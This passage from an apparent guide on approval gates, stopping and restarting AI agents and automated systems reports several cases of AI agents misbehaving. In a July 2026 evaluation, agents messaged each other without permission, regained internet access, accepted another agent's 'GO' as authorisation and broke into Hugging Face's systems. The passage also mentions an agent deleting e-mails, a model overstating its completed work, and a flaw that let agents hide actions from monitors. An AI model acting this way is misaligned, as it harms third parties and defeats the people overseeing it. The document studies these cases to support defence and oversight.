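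The harness is therefore a natural place for an approval step. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, describe such a checkpoint as a point where execution pauses until a person gives permission, clarification or other input. Suppose an agent that tidies a company's records proposes to delete 3,000 old customer files:

1. The harness compares the proposal with its rules, or with a risk score from another model, and holds it.
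2. A reviewer receives a summary and a choice.
3. If she approves, the harness deletes the files. If she refuses, it blocks the deletion and informs the agent.
4. If she doesn't answer in time, the harness carries out its default.

The third step can fail without anyone noticing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which may record a refusal while the agent can still act, from an effective gate, which blocks a refused action at the point of execution. Both can look the same on the reviewer's screen. An organisation can check which it has by refusing a harmless test action and seeing whether it still runs.

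Telling an agent to ask first is weaker than enforcing an approval step, because the model must interpret what counts as permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives an example from the July attack. One agent wrote in its reasoning that running code on another company's systems was unauthorised, and held off. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and went ahead. An approval step should accept permission only from an authenticated reviewer, never from text the agent has read.

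The reviewer's decision also depends on how the action is summarized. "Remove outdated records" and "permanently delete 3,000 files, 212 of them opened this month" could describe the same action. Jarmak warns that a reviewer may appear ineffective because the interface hid the evidence the reviewer needed. An agent's own account is a poor substitute for that evidence. In one set of 1,750 test runs that Jarmak cites, one of the four models submitted work in every trial, but an external check found it had solved only 44% of the tasks. The harness should therefore show the exact command, the number of files and whether a backup exists.

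### When nobody answers

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, points out that toolkits for building agents, such as LangGraph, supply the function that pauses an agent but do not assess whether a developer's approval policy works well. A company that builds an agent with one of these toolkits has to choose the default itself.

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* documentation describes a monitor, available to developers, that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions asynchronously, so the agent does not wait for the result. If the monitor detects a potential problem, it can stop the conversation without a person present, but the agent may already have completed an action. The monitor can also miss problems or flag legitimate work, so OpenAI advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

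OpenAI used a different arrangement for a model that its own staff ran on long tasks. According to IT Brief UK, if the monitor paused a session, the user could review what had happened and decide whether the model should continue. This gives restart authority to the person who started the task. She knows what she asked for, but she also wants the task finished and may know less about the danger than a security engineer would. If a session is paused while she is away, it presumably stays paused until she returns.

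The best default when no reviewer responds depends on the action. Suppose an agent asks at 6 p.m. for permission to send a price offer to 300 customers, and the reviewer has gone home. If the harness sends the offer by default, nobody can take it back. If the harness waits indefinitely, she may approve the request at 8 the next morning without knowing that the price changed at 7. Having the request expire after an hour would be safer, because the agent would then have to submit a new one with current figures.

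Other requests cannot wait until morning. An agent that looks after a company's website may ask at 3 a.m. to restart a failed server. If a restart is easy to reverse and the website is already down, the company could approve restarts in advance and still hold any request to delete data. Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority in this way, one class of action at a time. A hundred successful restarts are weak evidence that the agent can delete data safely. Jarmak also wants some actions to require approval permanently.

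Repeated refusals need a separate rule, because a refusal stops one action while the task continues. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible. Before the July attack, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation that the agents were attempting. These made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the attack. OpenAI says it is extending its training to reward models for asking for clarification or stopping safely when a task is broken.

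An organisation using agents can also build safeguards into the harness, outside the model. For example, the harness could pause the whole task after three refused requests and prompt a person to check whether the task is possible at all. This could help because a reviewer who sees each request separately may not notice that they are all attempts to reach the same forbidden result.

### How more requests can make approval less safe

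Someone who has approved 200 harmless requests may approve the next without reading it, a problem known as approval fatigue. Turan compares two guards (software that decides which actions need approval), one that sends its reviewer five requests a day and one that sends 500. The second may be less safe than it seems, because its reviewer must divide the same limited attention among far more requests.

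Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deploying software, and deliberately included many hard cases. He labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Fixed rules scored the clear actions for risk, and an AI model scored the less obvious ones from 0 to 100. The guard allowed any action below a chosen score and sent the rest to a reviewer.

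Each mistake had an assumed penalty: 5 points for running an action that needed approval, 50 for running one that the guard should have blocked, and 1 for asking about an action that was safe or should have been blocked. With these penalties, letting all 125 actions run adds up to 52 × 5 + 31 × 50 = 1,810 points, and asking about all of them adds up to 42 + 31 = 73. A guard that minimises the total penalty will therefore ask about almost everything, which is what Turan found.

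That calculation assumes a reviewer who never makes mistakes. Turan then replaced her with one who tires. She catches every dangerous action until the number of requests, *n*, exceeds her capacity, *C*. After that, her chance of catching one is

*r* = 1 − 0.02 × (*n* − *C*),

and it never falls below 0.2. With a capacity of 25, she catches the 25th dangerous request for certain, the 45th with a probability of 60%, and any from the 65th onwards with a probability of only 20%.

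Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent proposes 100 actions a day, 10 of them dangerous and spread evenly through the day. By the formula, a reviewer who has to check all 100 misses an average of 44% of the dangerous ones, or 4.4 a day. Now suppose a filter lets 60 actions through without review, including one dangerous action by mistake. She checks the other 40 and misses about 6% of the 9 dangerous ones, or 0.5. The filter has let through a dangerous action that she might have caught, but the total that get through falls from 4.4 a day to 1.5, a drop of about two-thirds.

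Turan's simulation gives the same pattern for the 125 actions:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send her | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she checks everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Even at the best setting, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 lets through about 35 of the 83 unsafe actions, which is too many to justify running an agent this way. Increasing the reviewer's capacity helps more than adjusting the guard. For a reviewer with a capacity of 10, checking the best share of actions instead of all of them reduces the miss rate by 13 percentage points. Raising her capacity to 50 reduces it by another 34 points. An organisation could get a similar effect by adding reviewers or running fewer agents at once. It could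 also remove the agent's access to whatever makes most of the requests dangerous.

An attacker can also exploit the reviewer's fatigue. In another simulation, Turan placed one malicious action after a series of harmless ones. A cautious guard that referred 88% of harmless actions to the reviewer had sent her 44 requests after 50 harmless actions, and she then approved the malicious action 40% of the time. A guard that referred only 26% kept her within her capacity for about 100 harmless actions. After about 250, however, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time against both guards.

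Turan assumed the fatigue formula rather than measuring fatigue in people, and he acknowledges that the benefit of asking less often follows directly from that assumption. The formula makes no allowance for rest and treats a one-line request and a 40-page change as equally tiring. It also overstates reviewers' accuracy by assuming that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes. The experiments on automation bias described earlier don't provide the missing measurements, since they mostly tested haste or bad advice and did not vary the number of requests.

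The paper's other results come from the 125 labelled actions. Three reviewers simulated by a language model reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the "cautious" one called 45 safe. Real reviewers might differ more or less, and the reference labels were one author's judgement. Turan also limits the argument to decisions without a clear right answer. He excludes bank fraud, where the truth eventually emerges and a bank can measure whether its staff or its software predicts fraud better.

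The simulations are therefore a reason to measure fatigue, but their exact percentages should not set policy. An organisation could mix a few harmless test requests that ought to be refused into a reviewer's ordinary stream, then compare how many she catches in the first and last hours of a shift. A sharp fall would be evidence from its own staff that the approval step sends reviewers too many requests.

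### What continues after the agent stops

Summer Yue, a researcher at Meta, has reported that an AI agent deleted e-mails that should have been kept. Stopping an agent in such a case saves the messages it has not yet deleted, but the others can be recovered only if a copy exists where the agent could not delete it. Jarmak describes a database incident in which the same failure could affect both the live data and the recovery data, and adds that a warning in an agent's instructions does not reduce what the agent is able to do.

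Payments are harder to take back. Suppose a company stops an agent that pays suppliers at 10 a.m., with these payments of £2,000 each in progress:

| State of the payments | Number | Amount | What stopping the agent achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet created | 30 | £60,000 | Prevents them |
| Waiting for the bank's 10:30 batch | 5 | £10,000 | Nothing, unless someone cancels them in time |
| Completed | 12 | £24,000 | Nothing, and staff have to ask for the money back |

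The agent's own screen would show no activity from 10 a.m., although another £10,000 could leave half an hour later. An opinion article in Gulf News similarly warns that people may take a quiet dashboard to mean that a problem is over while connected services are still processing earlier instructions.

The article also relays August 2026 guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). According to the NCSC, ending the agent's own processes may not be enough, and emergency controls may also have to restrict network access and interrupt the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models. An agent cut off from its model cannot plan a new step, but a script it has already scheduled will still run without the model. Restricting the network stops the script from reaching other systems.

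The NCSC recommends giving agents access only to the resources they need for their tasks, and watching for attempts to gain more. Limiting access also makes an agent easier and safer to stop, because staff have fewer places to check. For example, if an agent can read invoices but not pay them, staff won't have to trace any payments after stopping it.

Staff also have to withdraw the agent's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it into other systems. If several programs share one key, withdrawing it stops all of them, so a reviewer may hesitate. Giving each agent its own key avoids the problem. Someone should also check whether the agent created or copied other keys while it was running.

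The system that receives an agent's instructions must enforce the withdrawal of that agent's authority. Suppose a company moves a job from agent A to agent B, but the message telling A to stop never arrives, so A keeps working. In the scheme Jarmak describes, each transfer of authority gets a number, and the receiving system checks the agent's number before accepting a change. If A's number is 6 and the current one is 7, the system rejects A's change even though A never received the message to stop.

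A company can arrange all of this only within its own systems. Reid and colleagues distinguish between agents that one organisation governs entirely, agents that several organisations run under agreed rules, and agents on the open internet. In the first case, the company can stop every agent involved. But if its purchasing agent has placed an order with a supplier's sales agent, the company can stop only its own agent. It has to ask the supplier to stop the order, so it needs a telephone number for someone who can do that.

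Restarting an agent can also cause harm. Suppose somebody stops an agent after it sends a payment but before it records the payment. When the agent restarts, its records still show the invoice as unpaid, so it may pay again. Jarmak's remedy is to record the intention to pay and give the payment a unique number before sending it. The restarted agent then retries with the same number, and the payment system returns the earlier result instead of making a second payment. If the payment system can't do this, a person has to compare the agent's records with the payment system's before the restart.

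### Rehearsing the stop

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill" before agents get access to any system. Staff order an agent to stop, then check that it has stopped acting and can no longer reach other systems. An agent's reply that it has stopped would not be enough to pass. The article also recommends running the drill with agents working as a team, since testing one agent at a time can miss what several can do together.

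A stop drill proves little if the agent is idle when it begins, because an idle agent is easy to stop. Jarmak proposes testing recovery by interrupting an agent at five points, from before it has started the work to after it has safely recorded it. The difficult point is when the agent has sent an instruction but not yet recorded the result. The payment example suggests measuring, in each drill, the time until the last effect and the number of actions that staff later find in an unknown state.

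A drill on live systems interrupts real work, but a copy may lack the connections that cause trouble. A company can compromise by running the drill on live systems with test accounts and small payments between its own bank accounts. This still doesn't test how outside suppliers would respond, which the company can do only with their agreement.

### July 2026: noticed, attributed, contained

The agents in the July attack were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access, and they ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. The dates below come from OpenAI.

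| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team observes unauthorised messages between agents and disallowed internet access |
| 5 July | The security team opens an incident after the agents' activity causes an outage |
| By 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the affected service and withdrawn the agents' credentials, and evaluations have resumed |
| 11 July | Agents first run commands on Hugging Face's systems |
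| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI prompts an investigation, and OpenAI begins stopping the evaluation runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

Eight days after its agents first ran commands at Hugging Face, OpenAI noticed the activity that led to its investigation. It attributed the intrusion to its own agents a day later. OpenAI's summary gives the day it began stopping the runs but not the day the last one ended. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its models were responsible.

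Detection alone took longer than the attack, so by the timing condition in the first section, reducing review time or stop latency could not have prevented the harm. But people at OpenAI had seen warning signs since late May. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the messages between agents or understand their significance. They treated the outage as a fault in one service, repaired it and let the evaluations resume. Agents regained internet access on 8 July, the date OpenAI gives for the rebuilt service.

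The evaluations restarted once the service worked again. A stricter condition would have required an explanation of why the agents had been behaving as they did. That might have delayed the evaluations for weeks, and in early July OpenAI had little reason to think the delay worthwhile. The people deciding on the restart would have had a reason if they had known about the late-May observations.

OpenAI already had software that scanned its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. It monitored many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI says the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. This estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring using what it had learned about the agents' actions.

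The independent evidence covers the attack better than the response. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) draws on six days that two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent at OpenAI. It covers 7 to 13 July, the period that OpenAI had defined as in scope. That period ended six days before OpenAI's alert, so the evidence for when OpenAI noticed and attributed the attack comes mainly from the company itself.

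Commercial agents do not necessarily behave this way. OpenAI tested how readily a model compromises infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation, and found that the tendency could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and harness OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. An ordinary company is more likely to face a mistaken payment than an attack by its own agents.

### Thirty minutes to clear an alarm

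After the attack, OpenAI adopted a rule for its most severe alerts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says such an alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

This sets a conservative default for uncertainty. The teams can act when they have no explanation for what an agent is doing, without having to prove that it is dangerous.

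The 30 minutes start when the teams receive the alert. OpenAI aims to send alerts within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting concerning activity, so an hour could pass before anyone orders a pause, and the stop itself takes additional time. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in a forensic analysis cited by The Decoder. At that average rate, agents would carry out about 290 actions in an hour, which is enough to do serious damage but less than 2% of the total.

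The published rule also depends on a person answering the page and pausing the activity. It does not mention software that will pause it if nobody answers, so the activity may continue. OpenAI says it is working towards fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems, which would close this gap. Such a system would also stop legitimate work whenever the monitor raised a false alarm, so whether researchers tolerate it will depend on how often that happens.

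Monitoring also takes computing power, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of the amount used by the model activity being monitored. The company now requires monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July evaluations. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

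### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI had paused one model for its behaviour before learning of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff observed failures that earlier tests had missed, and the company paused access. It then built new tests from those failures, improved the model's training, added monitoring of whole sessions and gave users more control before restoring limited access.

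OpenAI's response to Hugging Face was broader. It quarantined the model mainly responsible and paused all research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then examined the jobs one by one.

A second concern arose on 7 August, when OpenAI told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

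On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that some training, including the largest planned runs, remained on hold while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued.

The next pause came in September, after a research model gained limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October, so the pause would have begun on 20 September.

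| What OpenAI paused | Stated condition or work before restarting | Latest reported state |
|---|---|---|
| Internal access to a model for long tasks | New tests, better training, monitoring of whole sessions | Limited access restored by 20 July |
| Research jobs that could run code or use internet tools | A security review of each job | Some resumed by 18 August |
| Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Safer research environments, wider monitoring | Ended after two weeks |
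| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Tested safeguards and more evidence that the models behave as intended | Still on hold on 26 August |
| Astra jobs below the new security standard | Move to environments that meet the standard | Many still paused on 18 August |
| Training and internal use of the most advanced models, September | Security tests, repairs, better monitoring and shutdown systems | Resumed on 1 October |

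Some of the conditions are easier to check than others. An engineer can check whether a job runs in an environment that meets a written security standard, but "more evidence" that a model behaves as intended is much vaguer. OpenAI did not publish how much evidence would be enough for its largest run, so an outsider could not have predicted when the pause would end or known afterwards whether the company had kept to its condition.

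In August, OpenAI may have been unable to set a precise threshold because it was still finding out which behaviour to test for. It also needed to run models to get the evidence, which a complete halt would have prevented. Smaller training runs could reveal bad behaviour at lower risk, though they might miss problems that appear only in larger or longer runs. For similar reasons, OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

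### Who decided, and who checked

OpenAI's August posts describe the pauses as the company's decisions and don't name who ordered them. Under the formal process in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Axios reported that this policy required OpenAI to slow work on Astra until the right safeguards were in place. It is unclear from the posts whether OpenAI used this process to order the two-week pause in training.

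Under the 30-minute rule, the teams on call are responsible for the pause when an alert is urgent. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve its restart, but it did not identify those people in its August summary. Without that information, a researcher whose run has stopped and the security engineer who stopped it could each believe they have the authority to approve the restart.

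Before the October restart, OpenAI used teams of AI agents running its strongest models to try to escape from its research environments, according to *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which it published on 23 October. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses, which OpenAI fixed. The Tribune quotes OpenAI as saying it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. A more difficult route could still exist, and a stronger model might find it.

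OpenAI announced the restart 22 days after it happened. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had published the results of a separate pilot review the day before the announcement. Earlier in the year, they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. Neither news report mentions an outside check of the September repairs before training restarted.

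## What the cases share, and a worked playbook

The organisations in the earlier cases ran very different systems, but each had to settle the same few points before an incident. The table compares what each one decided.

| Case | Who could stop it | Trigger | If nobody acted | Time limit | Who could restart | Rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital's router | Technicians, without instructions on when | None | Trading went on | None | Not settled | None reported |
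| US reactors | Licensed operators | Set points, broken equipment | Automatic trip for fast faults | One hour to several days | Plant staff, under the specifications | Timed drop of the control rods |
| Airliner landings | The crew | Unstable approach below a set height | The aircraft lands | About 30 to 60 seconds | The crew, on a new approach | Yes, often from a standard point |
| Cruise | The car, remote staff, the company, the regulator | A detected collision | The car pulled over and the fleet kept running | None for the fleet | The regulator | None reported |
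| Waymo | The car, remote staff, the company | Sometimes a dark traffic light | The car waited | None published | The company | None reported |
| Australian benefit cancellations | The department's Secretary | None | Cancellations went on | None | The Secretary | None reported |
| Hawaii's missile alert | Alert staff | None for a false alert | The alert stood | None | Not applicable | 26 drills of a checklist without a correction |
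| Michigan's sepsis alarm | A hospital committee | Nurses' complaints | Alerts went on | None reported | Not reported | None reported |
| OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | The company's own teams | None that worked in time | The agents kept running | None then, 30 minutes now | Not named publicly | None reported |

In every case, somebody had the power to stop the system, so missing triggers explain more of the harm than missing authority does. At Knight and in Australia's employment department, capable people had reason to worry but no written instruction that required them to act. In most of the cases, the system also kept running when nobody acted, often because nobody had chosen a different default.

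Restarts and rehearsals received the least attention. Only the reactors had detailed written conditions for restarting. Hawaii's alert staff and many airline crews rehearsed, but not the most difficult part.

Most of these cases became well documented because something went wrong, so organisations that paused a system quickly and without fuss are largely missing from the sample.

The cases differ most on whether stopping is safe. Australia's pause left people with an income they already had, and disconnecting Knight's router would have lost the company some business. But reactor fuel needs cooling after a shutdown, a go-around is a demanding manoeuvre, and a stationary robotaxi can block an ambulance. An instruction to stop is incomplete for systems like these, so the playbook also has to specify the state in which the system should wait, and somebody has to test that state beforehand.

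### A right to override

*Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) sets out an unusually complete design for such a playbook. It proposes rules for interrupting the software that controls heating in public buildings, electricity supply and traffic lights. Under these rules, three different bodies can order a pause.

| Pause | Who orders it | Reason | Longest duration |
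|---|---|---|---|
| Operator stop | A duty engineer | Immediate risk to safety or to the system's integrity | 4 hours |
| Municipal pause | A designated city official | A measure of fairness, accessibility or service is past its limit | 72 hours |
| Civic board hold | A standing board with community members | Serious, persistent or systemic harm | 30 days |

An engineer may act before the evidence is complete if immediate harm is plausible. The official and the board must cite a measurement past its limit. Any resident may request a pause, but only the official or the board can grant one.

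Mushkani suggests numbers for three of the triggers. The first is a predicted hazard rate of one event in 10,000 hours. The second is 30 minutes in a day without access for a particular group, such as wheelchair users when a lift is out of order. The third is a disparity ratio of 1.2, which is the harm to a protected group divided by the harm to everyone else, each measured relative to the group's needs. If a power company cuts 12% of the electricity that protected customers need and 10% of what others need, the ratio is 1.2. Cities would set their own limits. City staff and community organisations advised on the design but did not endorse the numbers.

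Each pause switches the system to a fallback that engineers have already tested. Traffic lights change to a fixed timetable with a walk signal in every cycle. Buildings stay between 20°C and 24°C while people are inside. Power cuts rotate between districts, with exemptions for clinics and lifts.

Mushkani simulated one example of each system.

| Simulation | Measure | Automated control | With the override |
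|---|---|---|---|
| Power shortage | Electricity cut from protected customers | 49.72 MWh | 14.22 MWh |
| | Electricity cut from everyone else | 26.78 MWh | 62.29 MWh |
| | Disparity ratio | 5.61 | 0.69 |
| Community centre on a cold day | Hours of discomfort for older visitors | 2 | 0 |
| | Energy used | 6,920.5 kWh | 6,997.5 kWh |
| Traffic on a 4 × 4 street grid | Median pedestrian wait | 90.4 s | 55.9 s |
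| | Mean vehicle delay | 48.2 s | 54.2 s |
| | Mean deviation from the planned gap between buses | 1.59 min | 0.87 min |

The override in the first simulation shifted cuts onto ordinary customers without saving any electricity, so they lost more than twice as much as before. Relative to their needs, they lost about 1.45 times as much as protected customers, which would break the 1.2 limit if it applied in both directions. A city may well want that result when the protected customers have medical needs, but it should make that choice openly.

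The community centre used about 1% more energy. In the traffic simulation, pedestrians waited 48 seconds less on average, and vehicles were delayed 6 seconds more. If each vehicle carried one person, total waiting time would fall as long as there was more than one pedestrian for every eight vehicles.

### What the simulations leave open

All the data are synthetic, and Mushkani presents the results as relative effects under stylised conditions, not as forecasts for a real city. The baselines also make improvement easy because they have exactly the faults that the fallback corrects. The automated power controller disadvantages protected customers by design, and the heating turns down at 8 p.m. although older visitors stay until 10.

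For pause authority, the more important limitation is that the simulations contain no people who hesitate, disagree or fail to answer. They are a useful test of the fallbacks, but they provide no evidence for dividing authority among an engineer, an official and a board, or for the time limits of 4 hours, 72 hours and 30 days.

Mushkani also offers a formal guarantee that if the fallback keeps the disparity ratio at or below 1.2 at every step, the ratio for the whole pause will stay within that cap too. This mostly restates the assumption, and it can fail when the two groups use electricity at different times. Suppose the company cuts 60% of protected customers' demand and 50% of everyone else's during a severe evening shortage, then 12% and 10% overnight. The ratio is 1.2 in both periods. But if protected customers need 90 MWh in the evening and 10 MWh overnight, while everyone else needs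 10 and 90, protected customers lose 55% of their total and everyone else loses 14%. The ratio for the whole pause is nearly 4. A city that wanted the guarantee would have to apply the cap to running totals.

The largest gap is in how a pause ends. Mushkani sets maximum durations but does not say what happens when a pause runs out, whether anyone may renew it, or who may restart the automated control. A duty engineer could perhaps order six consecutive four-hour stops and keep the system off all day without asking anyone.

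The published algorithm makes the problem worse. It starts a timer when a measurement passes its limit, but at each step it returns to automated control if all measurements are acceptable. In the traffic simulation, the trigger is a median pedestrian wait of more than 60 seconds, and the fallback reduces that wait to 55.9 seconds. Read literally, the algorithm would then bring back the controller that caused the long waits, and the lights could keep switching between the controller and the fallback. Mushkani presumably intends the timer to prevent this, but a city would have to write that rule itself.

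### Measuring whether review works

A playbook that names the right people can still fail if they are too slow or too tired. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists seven conditions for effective human review and a way to measure each. The paper is about AI that writes, defends and tests software, but most of the measures would also suit a bank's fraud desk.

| Condition | Measure |
|---|---|
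| Competence | Share of planted faults that the reviewer finds without the machine's help |
| Time | Median review time compared with the decision window, and the length of the queue |
| Information | Fields missing from the records of past decisions |
| Independent judgement | Share of decisions in which the reviewer recorded a view before seeing the machine's |
| Vigilance | Planted faults found over time, and overrides compared with the machine's error rate |
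| Organisational independence | Reporting lines and a register of conflicts of interest |
| Authority to halt | Time-to-halt in exercises, and a log of the drills |

Time-to-halt is the most useful of these for a playbook because it tests people and equipment together. The clock should start early enough to include the minutes spent finding someone allowed to order the halt and, as with stop latency, should run until the system's last effect.

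Two of the measures, the override rate and the median review time, need care. Ghanem argues that a reviewer who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not really reviewing. But if the machine is wrong once in 1,000 decisions, a reviewer who sees 200 of them has an 82% chance of seeing no errors. A desk should also record its slowest reviews, because the median doesn't show them.

Instead of setting numbers, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, ask whether reviewers have the right information, can notice what matters in it, interpret it correctly and are able to act, and whether an effective intervention is available at that moment. They count willingness as part of being able to act, and it depends partly on how much responsibility a reviewer feels and how much risk she will tolerate. Ghanem's measures could miss a reviewer who has the button and the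 training but is afraid to use them.

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether harm becomes rarer and less severe. That is the right test, but serious incidents are too rare for most organisations to apply it directly. Ghanem's seven indicators are more practical substitutes, though a desk could score well on all of them and still have a trigger that never goes off.

### The legal clock for a suspect payment

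A bank's payment screening is a good worked example because British law limits how long the conservative default can last. HM Treasury's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* amended regulation 86 of *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* for sterling payments within the United Kingdom that the payer has authorised and the payee did not initiate. The amended version was still in force in August 2026.

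An automatic hold is fairly safe until the end of the next business day, the ordinary deadline for a payment. To use the longer delay of up to four business days, the bank must by then have grounds to suspect that particular payment. The FCA expects banks to consider both what their software has found and the specific circumstances of the transaction, so a bank that relied on a fraud score alone would be taking a legal risk.

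The notice to the customer must give the reasons for the delay and say what the bank needs from her. The bank owes her any charges and interest the delay causes, even if it then refuses the payment. Larger companies can agree with their bank to opt out of the delay rules, so under the playbook the bank has to identify those customers and decide their cases within the ordinary deadline.

Reasonable national figures now exist for the cost of releasing a fraudulent payment. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) cites industry figures showing almost half a million scams over the main instant-payment system in 2025, with losses of £460.9 million, or a little over £900 per scam. According to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026), banks and other payment firms reimbursed victims £249.6 million over twelve months.

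The sending and receiving banks split each reimbursement equally. If wrongly holding a payment costs £20 and releasing a fraudulent one costs £900, the cost rule favours a hold when the chance of fraud exceeds 2.2%. A sending bank that counts only its half of the loss would set the threshold at 4.3% and release payments it should hold, so the playbook below uses the whole loss.

The £20 is a guess, and a bank will find little outside data to help refine it. Frontier Economics could not quantify the harm from extra obstacles to payment. In a parliamentary answer reposted in Parallel Parliament's *Payments*, the government said the Treasury does not collect data on the use of the delay power. Each bank therefore has to measure the effects of its own holds.

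### The playbook

The bank and its numbers here are invented. Only the legal deadlines are real. The playbook first settles who may do what.

| Role | May pause | May restart |
|---|---|---|
| Any employee | One payment or one payee's account for 30 minutes, by calling the fraud desk | Nothing |
| Reviewer, six on each shift | One payment, or all payments to one account | A single payment |
| Shift lead, with a deputy | Any group of payments, or the fraud model | Any group of payments |
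| Head of payment risk, with a deputy | The whole payment service | The fraud model and the whole service |

There are three triggers:

- The software holds a payment when the chance of fraud exceeds the threshold for its amount, which is 2.2% for £900.
- When the expected wait for a reviewer passes 30 minutes, the shift lead must sort the held payments by destination and look for a common cause.
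- When the model holds more than five times its usual number of payments for that hour, or less than a fifth, the shift lead must pause the model.

The lower limit in the last trigger matters because a model that has stopped detecting fraud raises few or no alerts. While the model is off, the bank's software runs in fallback mode, in which it holds every first payment of more than £500 to a new payee until the customer has spoken to staff, and lets all other payments through.

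The next table gives the deadlines for a payment that arrives at 10 a.m. on a Thursday in a week without public holidays. The bank stops work on each case at 4 p.m. to leave a margin before the legal deadline.

| Deadline | What a person should have done | Default if nobody has |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, 10:30 a.m. | Read the alert | The payment stays on hold, and the shift lead gets a call |
| Friday, noon | Released the payment, or recorded grounds and told the customer | The shift lead takes over the case |
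| Friday, 4 p.m. | Settled whether there are grounds | The software releases the payment |
| Wednesday, 4 p.m. | Paid or refused, and told the customer | The software refuses the payment if the contract permits it |

The default changes direction twice. On Friday afternoon, the bank may have to send a payment that could be fraudulent because nobody has reviewed it. That is uncomfortable, but the bank can't use the longer delay without grounds, and it can refuse a payment only under the terms that already govern refusals. The noon deadline is meant to make this rare. The last row applies only to payments with recorded grounds, and the bank should resolve those before the Wednesday limit if it can.

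The bank drafts a template for the customer notice in advance. The notice identifies the held payment and explains why the bank held it, what the customer should do and what will happen if she does not reply. It contains no link or telephone number and asks her to call the number on her card, because fraudsters can copy a bank's messages. A person answers that line. Staff do not send the notice if they suspect the customer herself. Otherwise, they also tell her when they reach a decision.

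When an account turns out to be fraudulent, the reviewer removes it from every customer's trusted list and then deals with the payments those approvals allowed, as in any revocation. She cancels scheduled payments, holds those in the queue and asks the receiving bank to freeze money already sent.

The head of payment risk may restart the model once an engineer has written down the cause of the fault, the repaired model has given sensible scores to the previous week's payments, and fewer than 20 payments are waiting for review. For the first hour, the model handles only a tenth of payments. If nobody can find the cause, the model stays off, and the head of payment risk must decide each day whether the fallback is still adequate.

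Four times a year, the bank runs a drill with small payments between its own accounts, at least once at night without warning. An observer orders a pause, and the bank passes if the last test payment leaves less than two minutes later. In one drill, the shift lead does not answer, to test whether the deputy does. In another, nobody answers, which tests the defaults. Each drill includes a customer notice and a restart, because organisations tend to leave these out.

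### An ordinary hour and a surge

In an ordinary hour, the invented bank sends 20,000 payments and holds 40. Two are scams. That is roughly plausible for a bank with a twentieth of the national total, since Frontier Economics counts about 35,000 scam payments a month. Thirty of the held payments need 4 minutes each, and ten need a 15-minute telephone call. The work takes 270 minutes, and the six reviewers have 360 minutes between them. They see most alerts within a few minutes and can check at most about 53 payments an hour.

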